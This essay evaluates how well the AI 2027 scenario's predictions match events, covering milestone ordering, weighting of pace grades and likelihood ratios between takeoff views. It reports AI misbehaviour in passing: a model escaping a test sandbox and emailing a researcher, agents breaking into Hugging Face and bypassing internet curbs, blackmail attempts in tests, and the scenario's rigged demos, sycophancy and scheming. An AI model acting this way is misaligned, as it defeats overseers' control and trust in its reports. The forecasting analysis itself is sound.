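Events that are close together in the story can easily happen in the opposite order. Suppose real dates miss the story's dates by about three months (one standard deviation), independently for each event. Two events set one month apart will then happen in the wrong order 41% of the time, and two events set a year apart only 0.2% of the time. A judge therefore learns almost nothing if two events from January and February 2027 swap places, but a swap between events set a year apart is much stronger evidence that something in the story is wrong.

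### Events that have not happened yet

Medical researchers have to rank patients by survival while some of them are still alive. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) counts only the pairs whose order is known. If one patient died in March and another was alive in June, the first died earlier, whatever happens to the second. In the paper's example of five patients, six of the ten pairs are usable. *An evaluation of machine learning techniques to predict the outcome of children* (2020), which studied the cancer Hodgkin lymphoma, follows the same rule and drops every pair in which neither event has happened.

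In AI 2027, OpenAI's valuation and the superhuman coder are already in the right order, because one has happened and the other hasn't. The superhuman coder and the Chinese theft of Agent-2 can't be ordered yet, because neither has happened. The list of events should also include those that haven't happened. Otherwise it will contain 2027 events only if they came early, and the order will look worse than it is.

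### Eight milestones

The table lists eight milestones in the order they happen in the story and dates each chapter by its last month. The real date for SWE-bench Verified is approximate and comes from the maker of the AI 2027 Tracker.

| Milestone | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | About spring 2026 |
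| China starts to nationalise AI research | August 2026 | Not seen |
| Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | December 2026 | July 2025 |
| A company withholds a model with dangerous abilities | January 2027 | April 2026 |
| China steals the leading model's weights | February 2027 | Not seen |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Not yet |
| Government pressure pushes out people who worry about AI safety | May 2027 | February 2026 |

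Eight milestones make 28 pairs. Three pairs can't be ordered because neither event has happened, and a fourth, SWE-bench and the withheld model, can't be ordered because the two are too close together. Of the other 24, 15 are in the right order and nine are in the wrong order, so tau is (15 − 9)/24, or 0.25.

That's a poor score, but the errors are spread unevenly. The milestones about technology and money (the valuation, SWE-bench, the withheld model and the superhuman coder) are in the right order wherever the order is known. The four about governments score −0.2 among themselves. In the story, officials respond to what AI can do, but real governments seem to have moved largely on their own schedule. Still, each group has only five usable pairs.

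The 15 correct pairs are also weaker evidence than they look. In ten of them, one event has happened and the other hasn't. For example, anyone who put a valuation in 2025 and a superhuman coder in some later year would have got that pair right.

### The Pentagon dispute

Eight of the nine wrong pairs involve the two milestones about the Pentagon's relations with AI companies. Both matches come from *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had contributed to the scenario's timelines forecast. According to the review, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" because it had refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its AI, Claude. A federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted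 the terms Anthropic had refused and expanded its own contract.

The contract is a reasonable match, but it came earlier than the scenario predicted. It was nine months early if the passage about Pentagon contracts belongs in the early 2026 chapter, where FutureSearch places it, or 17 months early if it belongs in the late 2026 chapter, where it appears in the PDF edition.

The dispute is a much worse match. In the May 2027 chapter, people working on OpenBrain's models need security clearances, and some staff who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they will leak secrets. FutureSearch compares this with the government blacklisting a whole company built around safety. In both cases officials treat concern about safety as disloyalty. But AI 2027 contains no public fight between the government and a leading AI company. OpenBrain works to stay on good terms with the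 White House, and by July 2027 it has enough support from the President to fend off the regulations its rivals want. It's more accurate to say that the scenario left the dispute out than that it predicted it 15 months late.

FutureSearch also notes that the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, appears in both the story and the dispute. In the August 2027 chapter, officials plan to use it to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon threatened to use it for a very different purpose, to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions.

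Removing the dispute from the list raises tau from 0.25 to 0.53 (13 pairs in the right order and four in the wrong order). Removing the contract as well raises it to 0.82.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its testers reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. They said Anthropic hadn't trained the model directly for this skill, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In AI 2027, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker for much the same reason, because of the training that teaches it to code and browse the web. This is one of the scenario's best predictions, since it got both the event and its cause right.

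The date is harder to judge, because FutureSearch matches Mythos Preview to two chapters. Mythos Preview is four months late compared with Agent-1's hacking in the late 2025 chapter, but nine months early compared with OpenBrain's decision not to release Agent-2 in the January 2027 chapter. Both comparisons can be fair, because the scenario makes separate claims about when an AI becomes good at hacking and when one is too dangerous to release. But a judge who reports only the second comparison will make the scenario's timeline look too slow.

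The way Anthropic withheld its model only partly matches AI 2027. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences, and it published what the model could do. In the story, only about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know Agent-2's full abilities. That secrecy matters later because it keeps the public and America's allies from knowing how fast AI is improving.

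In another test, researchers told Mythos Preview to try to break out of a restricted computer environment. It combined four flaws to escape, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. FutureSearch compares this with Agent-2, which might be able to escape, copy itself and survive on its own, but concedes that Mythos Preview hadn't reached that level.

### China has not woken up on schedule

In the mid-2026 chapter of AI 2027, the General Secretary commits China fully to AI. Companies start to share their research, and within a year the best researchers join a single group led by DeepCent. That group uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and over 80% of new chips go to the data centre at Tianwan.

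When the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in August 2026, it said China had apparently not nationalised its AI research. The project's members aren't China experts, but they thought they would probably have heard about it. Early in the year, traders on Manifold had given nationalisation a 9% chance of happening in 2026. The chapter got this political decision wrong, but the project thought it had described China's position well, including its 12% share of the world's AI computing power. The project estimated that Chinese models were at least four months behind American ones, compared with about six in the story.

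In April 2026, FutureSearch took the lack of news from China as evidence that China would not play a major role, but the period the chapter covers still had more than four months left. By 7 October the milestone was only five weeks overdue, and the story allows a year for the merger, so the prediction could still be late instead of wrong.

Even the authors' summaries date China's awakening differently. The AI Futures Project's short summary on the scenario's website has China sending its new chips to the central data centre in 2026. Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten has China waking up around the same time as the US government, in early 2027. With Alexander's date, China wakes up after the withheld model in the story, as it does in reality.

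Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In the August 2027 chapter of AI 2027, China wants an arms control treaty and its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The real diplomacy came 11 months earlier and got further. It shows that China's leaders take advanced AI seriously, as the scenario predicted, but not that they are merging their companies.

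### Whether the risks came first

The AI 2027 Tracker shows the security and governance predictions running ahead of the capability predictions. Its maker concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them, citing Mythos Preview and the Pentagon's relations with AI companies.

Part of this pattern would appear even if risks and capabilities were equally late. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, explains that an observer can see the events that came earlier than expected but not those that will come later. Lehmann simulated a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right, and the forecaster still seemed to underestimate how often events happen until every due date had passed. Lehmann also found the effect in data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 of 2,018 questions were due after he collected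 the data, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

Many of the scenario's predictions about benchmarks and computing power were due in 2025, so by spring 2026 they could be late. Its most striking predictions about security and government are set in 2027, so at that point they could only be early or not yet due. Suppose 20 events were predicted for January 2027, and their real dates were spread symmetrically around that month with a standard deviation of nine months. About three would have happened by April 2026, and all three would look impressively early. The other 17 wouldn't count as late, because they wouldn't be due yet.

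Lehmann leaves out forecasts that aren't due yet. In October 2026, that removes AI 2027's withheld model, Pentagon contract and dispute. It leaves nationalisation in China, which nobody has seen, and OpenBrain's protection against criminal gangs and insiders, which the AI Futures Project didn't think real companies had achieved. On those two, governments and companies are behind schedule. But leaving forecasts out discards information, so a judge should also look at the causes.

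Mythos Preview doesn't show that hacking ability came before coding ability, because Anthropic says its coding ability produced its hacking ability. When a reader questioned his claim, the tracker's maker accepted that some benchmark scores and revenue were on time or ahead. But he thought there was still no clear evidence that AI was making AI research 1.5 times as fast. This narrower claim is more plausible. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is an excellent hacker and also triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, whereas real models may have become excellent hackers well before they could triple the speed of research.

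*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an unsigned scorecard from February 2026, puts alignment problems 12 to 18 months ahead of the scenario. It matches tests in which a Claude model tried to blackmail people to Agent-4's scheming in September 2027. But those tests were controlled experiments, while Agent-4 works against its company during real research. The closer match is Agent-1, which hides evidence of failure in a few "rigged demos" in late 2025. The scorecard also calls flattery 11 months early because it dates the problem to Agent-2, although Agent-1 is often sycophantic in the late 2025 chapter. Both problems are roughly on time when compared with that chapter.

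The best evidence for the tracker maker's claim came after he made it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a test in July. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In AI 2027, the safety team knows in January 2027 that Agent-2 could perhaps escape, but no AI acts against people's wishes on this scale until Agent-4.

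Companies also began to hold back earlier than in the story. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company dropped a planned release. In AI 2027, no leading company slows down for safety until late 2027, and then only in the slowdown ending. These events also came early, so Lehmann's warning still applies. But they happened outside a laboratory demonstration, and the scenario's 2026 chapters contain nothing similar. Pauses could change the order of later events by delaying technical milestones while politics continues.

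### Matching events to a story afterwards

The order score, tau, changes a great deal with the choice of matches, even though the events themselves stay the same. It is 0.25 for the first list of eight milestones and 0.82 without the contract and the dispute. If Mythos Preview is then matched to Agent-1's hacking instead of the withholding of Agent-2, the six remaining milestones are in perfect order and tau is 1.0.

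FutureSearch's author admits that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate, because there is no way to measure how many details were right or how close they were. The author instead asks readers to compare passages from AI 2027 with the news. The review offers about six matches, but they all come from Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon and the announcement of Mythos Preview, so they are weaker evidence than six unrelated matches would be. FutureSearch now forecasts superhuman coders a year earlier than it did before, partly because of these matches.

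A reviewer who searches a year of news for resemblances to a detailed story will find some for almost any story. If a scenario has 50 events and each has a 10% chance of resembling something in the news by luck, the reviewer can expect five matches even if the scenario has no merit. The number of matches means little unless the reviewer also reports how many events had none.

*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander about the group's next scenario, credits AI 2027 with predicting the takeover of coding agents in early 2026 and "something like the fight over Fable", an Anthropic model. The claim about coding agents can be checked against a dated chapter, but the claim about Fable is harder to check because "something like" could cover many different fights.

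A judge can reduce the problem by writing down, before the due date, what kind of real event would count for each milestone. When a theme appears in several chapters, the judge should use the earliest passage that fits, and each real event should count for only one milestone. Someone could also test the matching by mixing passages from AI 2027 with passages from an unrelated AI scenario, removing the names and dates, and asking people who know neither text to match them to the news. If the unrelated scenario gets as many matches, the resemblances are not evidence for AI 2027.

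## Combining hits and misses into an overall grade

The most quoted figure for *AI 2027* is that real progress has run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The AI Futures Project published it in February 2026, for the predictions about 2025, and by August its figure was about 75%. Both figures are averages, so they depend on which predictions are included and how they are weighted. In February, the same 15 predictions could have produced any figure from 58% to 84%.

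### How 15 predictions became 65%

The project gave every prediction a pace. If all 15 count equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The project preferred to average the predictions within each category and then average the categories. This gave results between 58% and 66%, and the headline figure of "roughly 65%" comes from the top of that range.

The two methods give different grades mainly because of computing power. Seven of the 15 predictions are about it, and most of those were on pace. When every prediction counts equally, these seven make up 47% of the grade.

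The median is higher still because it isn't affected by how bad the worst misses are. At least eight of the 15 predictions were progressing at 84% of the story's pace or faster, while a few had hardly moved.

The smaller data set below shows how this works. The paces for coding, money and uplift come from the earlier 2025 calculations, with the time horizon set at the midpoint of its two estimates. The four scores of 1.00 for computing power are round numbers standing in for "mostly on pace".

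| Category | Paces | Average | Weight if predictions count equally | Weight if categories count equally | Weight if uplift is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00; largest training run 0 | 0.80 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Coding ability | SWE-bench Verified 0.19; time horizon 0.85 | 0.52 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Money | Revenue 1.16; valuation 0.44 | 0.80 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
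| AI R&D uplift | 0.17 | 0.17 | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| **Overall pace** | | | **0.68** | **0.57** | **0.71** |

The median of the ten paces is about 0.93. As in February, the category average is the lowest of the usual choices and the median of individual predictions is the highest.

The choice affects the project's estimate of when AI will fully automate coding. The project divides the time from April 2025 to the start of 2027 by the pace. A pace of 84% gives spring 2027, 75% gives the summer and 65% gives December.

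### Whether computing power should count for less

The AI Futures Project explained in a footnote that it doesn't consider computing power as central as other areas, because most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable an AI will be for a given amount of computing power. Since it can track capability directly, it sees no reason to let computing power dominate the overall grade.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's grading supported this with a good example from Scott Alexander's review of older forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who modelled when transformative AI would arrive, came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they were badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra had assumed. Over four years, that compounds to an 81-fold improvement instead of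 a threefold one. Someone who graded Cotra's forecast mostly on chips and spending would have given it high marks even though its main conclusion was far off.

Several predictions can also describe a single purchase, as those about the cost, chips and power of OpenBrain's data centres do. A category has more predictions when it is easier to put numbers on, which is a bad reason to give it more weight.

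Weighting categories equally has its own problem, though. Uplift has the least evidence behind it, but in the small data set it counts for as much as the five predictions about computing power together. Leaving it out raises the result from 0.57 to 0.71. The result also depends on how the categories are divided, and would be 0.62 if revenue and valuation were separate.

The project's choice is still better than counting predictions equally, and it did not inflate the result, since it produced the lower grade. But equal weights are a judgement about what matters, and people can reasonably disagree. Steve Newman, who thinks uplift matters most, would put nearly all the weight on the lowest score in the table. Epoch AI describes a similar disagreement about benchmarks. Someone can expect advanced AI to come late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think the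 scores are a poor guide to how close it is. Epoch calls this a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of the company Mechanize. Two people who hold these views could agree on every score and still want different weights.

### Why August's 75% isn't ten points better than February's 65%

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Reality now seemed to be moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They used 75% for their calculations.

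The AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power from the list of predictions. It also left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because it had too little data on the real equivalent. It split uplift into public and internal estimates.

Each change is defensible. A grader who wants to know how fast AI is moving now learns little from a benchmark that was due a year ago. Splitting uplift was an improvement because the two parts can lead to different conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old speed. That argument fails once the company's internal models are included.

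But the changes make the two grades hard to compare. Dropping SWE-bench Verified, one of February's worst scores, from the small data set raises the category average from 0.57 to 0.66 without any change in actual progress. Dropping predictions about computing power that were on pace would lower the average, so the project's changes could account for most of the ten points or none of them.

February's headline grade of 65% is also near the top of its range of 58–66%, while August's 75% is near the bottom of its range of 70–90%. August's range covers different averaging methods, so it is fairer to compare it with the full range from February's methods, 58–84%. The two ranges overlap from 70% to 84%. Progress relative to the scenario probably sped up in 2026, since revenue and valuations both moved closer to its figures, but the headline grades are weak evidence of how much.

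Statisticians face this problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They price both baskets for the same month to separate the change in prices from the change in the basket. A grader can do the same by scoring the old list on the new date and the new list on the old date.

### When the parts move at different speeds

In February, the project's score for money was 80%. Newman took this to mean that revenue was at 80% of the prediction, as most readers would. But the score averaged revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with valuation, which was at 44% of it, so no measure of the business was at 80%.

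The grade also depends on whether the judge averages speeds or times. Suppose the story allows 12 months for each measure to reach its target. At 1.16 times the story's pace, revenue gets there in 10.3 months, and at 0.44 times, valuation takes 27.3 months. The average speed is 80% of the story's, but the average time is 18.8 months, which implies a speed of only 64% (12 divided by 18.8). A judge who plans to turn the grade into a delay should average the times. If a later event needs both targets, it has to wait 27.3 months for valuation, so neither average gives the right delay.

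The parts of the grade can also change quickly. Valuation had caught up by the spring of 2026, when Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead than before. Valuation could fall behind again by December, because the scenario has the leading company's value growing from $1 trillion in April 2026 to $2.5 trillion or $3 trillion at the end of the year (the authors have given both figures). A commenter on Second Thoughts expected about $2 trillion in December, which would be a pace of 0.86 to 0.91 if the scenario's value grows steadily between those dates.

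The widest split so far appeared in November 2026. METR had sent researchers into Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They estimated that progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario, or at about 1.3 times its pace. In August, the same group had scored the speedup from AI far below its other measures.

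This lead is very uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI is making progress about 1.24 times as fast. Under the scenario's rule that algorithms account for half of progress, the story reaches that level in early 2026, so reality would be at least six months behind. The same rule puts a speed-up of 1.7 times in January 2027, which would cut the lead from five months to about two. Outsiders can't do much to reduce this uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

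The technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the scenario projected, and Naam thinks the gap is widening.

Both could be right, because METR measured scores on well-specified tests at one company and Naam looked at messy everyday work at other companies. Averaging their results would give a pace close to the scenario's but hide the disagreement, which is the most interesting thing in the data.

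### Grading the story and grading its speed

The August grade included public salience, the project's biggest error. One of the scenario's authors later shared an argument from Twitter that salience shouldn't have been included. Public awareness matters for judging whether *AI 2027* described the world correctly, but it doesn't change how fast AI becomes capable. The author thought the project perhaps should have left salience out, which would have given shorter timelines. The commenter who had called the salience prediction wrong in spirit agreed that it should be graded separately.

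If salience were one of six equally weighted categories and scored zero, excluding it would raise an overall grade of 75% to 90%.

The argument is right for the question the project was asking. Its August post explains that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Under that assumption, public opinion can't affect the date. But a forecast of when things will really happen has to account for public opinion, because voters who worry about AI might persuade a government to restrict it.

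The same reasoning applies to valuation and revenue. Valuation reflects what investors expect, and it affects capability only through the computing power and staff their money buys. Revenue is more closely tied to real-world capability, and Kokotajlo argues that the relationship is fairly direct. But Newman finds revenue extremely high for such a young technology and extremely low for what the models can apparently do, which suggests that it also depends on how hard businesses find it to use AI. The August post adds that revenue depends on a company's profit margins and how much computing power it sets aside for customers.

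So the measures fall into groups that answer different questions, and a judge should grade each group separately.

| Area | Question it helps to answer | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (benchmarks, time horizons) | Can AI do what the scenario's models could do by this date? | SWE-bench Verified far behind; time horizon at 0.66 or 1.04 at the end of 2025 |
| Research speed-up (AI R&D uplift) | Is AI accelerating AI research, as the later plot requires? | 0.17 in February 2026; possibly ahead by November |
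| Investment (computing power, valuation) | Are companies getting the resources the story gives them? | Computing power mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run; valuation at 0.44, then about on trend |
| Adoption (revenue, usage) | Are people paying for AI and using it at work? | Revenue ahead |
| Politics (salience, government action) | Are the public and governments reacting as described? | Salience flat; no sign that China has nationalised AI research |

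Research speed-up has its own row because the scenario could be right about every benchmark and still fail if better models didn't speed up research. Capability and research speed-up are the most useful rows for predicting how soon AI will automate coding. Investment helps explain a delay. If computing power is on schedule and capability isn't, companies are getting less ability from each chip than the scenario assumed, and more money may not solve the problem.

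A speed grade such as the 75% doesn't count failures like the one in the politics row. In August, the project raised its estimate of the overall pace and, in the same post, called the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss" because China hadn't woken up.

### Counting verdicts instead of averaging speeds

The AI 2027 Tracker summarises its 53 predictions by counting how many have each status. In April 2026 the totals were:

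| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The top three rows add up to 27, or 51%. This is a share of predictions, while the project's 65% is a speed, so the two measure different things, although the tracker's maker thought they were roughly in line. If every prediction were running at exactly 65% of the expected pace, a strict judge would mark them all behind, and the share on track would be zero. If half the events happened exactly on time and the other half were never going to happen, the share would be 50%, and no single speed would describe the situation.

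The 51% also depends on which predictions the judge counts. Leaving out the nine that weren't testable yet gives 27 of 44, or 61%. Also leaving out the 13 rated "emerging", which isn't a verdict either, gives 27 of 31, or 87%. Partial hits cause a milder version of this problem in the State of AI Report. All three percentages are accurate, so the tracker should always publish its six counts beside any percentage.

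Unlike an average, a count can include claims without numbers, such as those about security and government, and one extreme result can't distort it. But a prediction that is a month late and one that is a year late both count as one "behind". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the AI forecasts of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warns that verdicts hide some uncertainty, because reasonable people can draw the line between "on track" and "open" in different places. It sensibly lists what evidence would change each grade and keeps a log of changes.

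### What a judge should publish

A judge should publish one line for each area, with every prediction in it, its pace or lag, and the date of measurement.

If the judge also wants an overall number, they should state what it measures, such as how fast AI is moving toward automating coding. They should then choose weights that suit that question before calculating any paces. In this example, salience would get no weight, and computing power might get a little because it affects what companies can build next. Uplift is important enough to deserve a lot of weight, but the evidence on it is weak, so the judge should show the result with and without it.

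The range of grades should cover every weighting a reasonable person might choose. For the 2025 predictions, a fair summary is that AI moved at 58–84% of the scenario's speed, and at about 65% if each category counts equally. Revenue was ahead, computing power was mostly on pace, coding ability was mixed, and uplift was far behind, though the uplift estimate was mostly guesswork. Whenever the list of predictions changes, the judge should publish the new grade beside the old list's grade for the same date.

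## Judging how much the early years can show about a takeoff

Real progress has run at roughly 65–75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and mostly in the direction the scenario describes. This doesn't by itself show that the chapters for 2027 will come true later, because they make the much bolder claim that AI will take over AI research and then reach superintelligence within months. Whether the early record supports that claim depends on how likely the same record would be if no such takeoff were coming.

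A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who expects a fast takeoff would have given a 0.7 chance that 2025 and 2026 would go roughly as they did, and someone with a rival view would have given 0.5. The ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4.

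A reader who thought a fast takeoff 20% likely started with odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.4 gives odds of 0.35, which is a probability of 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 26%. If the early years had gone badly for the scenario, the two probabilities would have been 0.3 and 0.5, and her belief would have fallen to about 13%. So on these numbers, the early years could not have changed her belief by more than about seven points.

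The result depends heavily on the rival's probability. If the rival would also have given 0.7, the ratio is 1 and her belief doesn't change. If the rival would have given only 0.1, the ratio is 7 and her belief rises to 64%.

She also shouldn't apply the ratio again for every correct prediction. Five ratios of 1.4 multiply to 5.4, which would take her from 20% to 57%. That would be right only if the five predictions were independent under each view. They aren't, because benchmark scores, revenue and valuations all rise if AI keeps improving. Five correct predictions of this kind are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

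### When the two views start to disagree

Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts that the early years can't tell us much. He compared an "explosive" view, on which AI that automates AI research quickly produces far more capable AI, with an "it's complicated" view, on which practical obstacles and gaps in AI's abilities slow progress. He wrote that these views "do not diverge in their predictions" until strong AGI arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans. If that were literally true, the likelihood ratio between the two views would be exactly 1 for everything before strong AGI.

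Lifland objected that Newman's own article spent much of its length looking for evidence that would distinguish the two views. Lifland expected a lot of such evidence before strong AGI, though people would need to read it carefully and run informative experiments to get more. He worried that in practice people wouldn't change their views, because there may be no obviously decisive evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much", adding that even this might be inadequate.

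With the correction, the claim is reasonable, and a ratio of 1.4 is one way to quantify "not much". Lifland's other comments suggest where to look for stronger evidence. He wrote that everyone agrees automating AI research takes more than coding, but that some people expect coding ability to carry over to the rest of the work, or to be enough to automate it. Observers can check part of this before strong AGI arrives by seeing whether models that code extremely well also get better at choosing experiments and interpreting results. Sarma and colleagues similarly regard AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains.

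One of Newman's readers objected that *AI 2027* is really two stories. In the first, things carry on normally until early 2027. In the second, AI leaps from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most white-collar work. The reader argued that even if the first story comes true, the second may not, because jobs are full of tedious work that AI shows no sign of being able to handle. The reader thought the scenario treated recursive self-improvement, AI making better AI, as a switch that solves every problem once turned on. The reader also expected mass unemployment to cause enough unrest to stop AI progress.

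AI 2027 has AI R&D uplift climb from 1.5x in early 2026 to 4x in March 2027, which is a steep rise but not a sudden jump. Even so, a continuing trend doesn't show that the feedback loop behind the later chapters will work. A takeoff in 2027 needs very good coding agents in 2026, so their absence would have been stronger evidence against the fast story than their arrival is for it.

### What a well-informed rival would have predicted

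Marcus accepted the prediction of stumbling agents in mid-2025 as soon as he read it, since such agents more or less existed already. He thought the events in each later passage were less likely to happen on time. So the mid-2025 agents can't count as evidence against his view, but the coding agents and hacking models of 2026 can, to the extent that he would have called them unlikely by then.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a better-documented rival view. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month as *AI 2027*, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The two teams and Carlini then wrote up what they agreed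 on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on nearly all current benchmarks, even the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. They agreed that AI would spread gradually through the economy until strong AGI arrived, and that automating part of AI research would speed up the research overall only modestly, because something else would then limit progress. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 authors only barely agreed.

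So a very high benchmark score in 2026 favours neither side. They disagree about what such a score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model can solve every problem in a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer. AI 2027 also describes a gap between benchmarks and real work, but a smaller one, and it treats RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. The essay appeared when most of 2025 was over, so it is a better guide to what this rival view predicted for 2026 than for 2025.

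A commenter on the essay asked about a case in which AI does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 while people still supply the ideas. Both teams could say this fits their views. Seeing how quickly AI takes over the remaining 30–40% would distinguish between those views, but there is little evidence of that yet.

The overlap extends to more ordinary sceptics. *My AI predictions for 2027* is a sceptic's list of what AI would and wouldn't be able to do by the end of that year. One of the scenario's authors replied to it on LessWrong and agreed with most of it as a median forecast. The author accepted the prediction that AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but not everything on the list, and thought AI might already be able to tell novel jokes. By August 2026, as Ajeya Cotra noted, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions.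 If any of those count as breakthroughs, they surprised both the sceptic and the author, so they aren't evidence for either view over the other.

The rivals also include people who expected language models to hit a wall in 2025 or 2026. They would have given a low probability to what happened. The invented 0.5 is an average over all the rivals. The table keeps that average but splits the rivals into two views.

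| View | Belief before | Probability of roughly what happened | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 0.7 | 26% |
| Steady progress without a fast takeoff | 60% | 0.6 | 67% |
| Progress stalls in 2025 or 2026 | 20% | 0.2 | 7% |

Nearly all the change comes from a stall becoming less likely. Steady progress gains about as many points as a fast takeoff, and the likelihood ratio between them is only about 1.2. One of Newman's commenters wrote that language models are inherently limited and that revenue growth has nothing to do with whether the 2027 forecasts are accurate. The early record is evidence against that view if the commenter expected those limits to stop progress by 2026, but it is little evidence either way if the commenter expects them to matter only in attempts to replace researchers with AI.

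### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The survey that asked people to forecast Gallup's poll result for 2025 also asked about AI's progress that year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited the 421 respondents through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, so the group helped to judge forecasts by people who largely shared its outlook. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

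The survey asked for values at the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model came out and greatly raised two of the starting scores.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
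| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group's forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench, and almost half too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion in revenue by the end of that year. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, which even from that higher base would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

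In the survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, so results near the higher forecasts would have been some evidence for short timelines. But the two groups forecast the benchmarks about equally well. On the survey's scoring, where higher is better and scores ranged from about −6 to 2, the short-timelines group averaged −0.014 and the longer-timelines group 0.059, a tiny difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.39).

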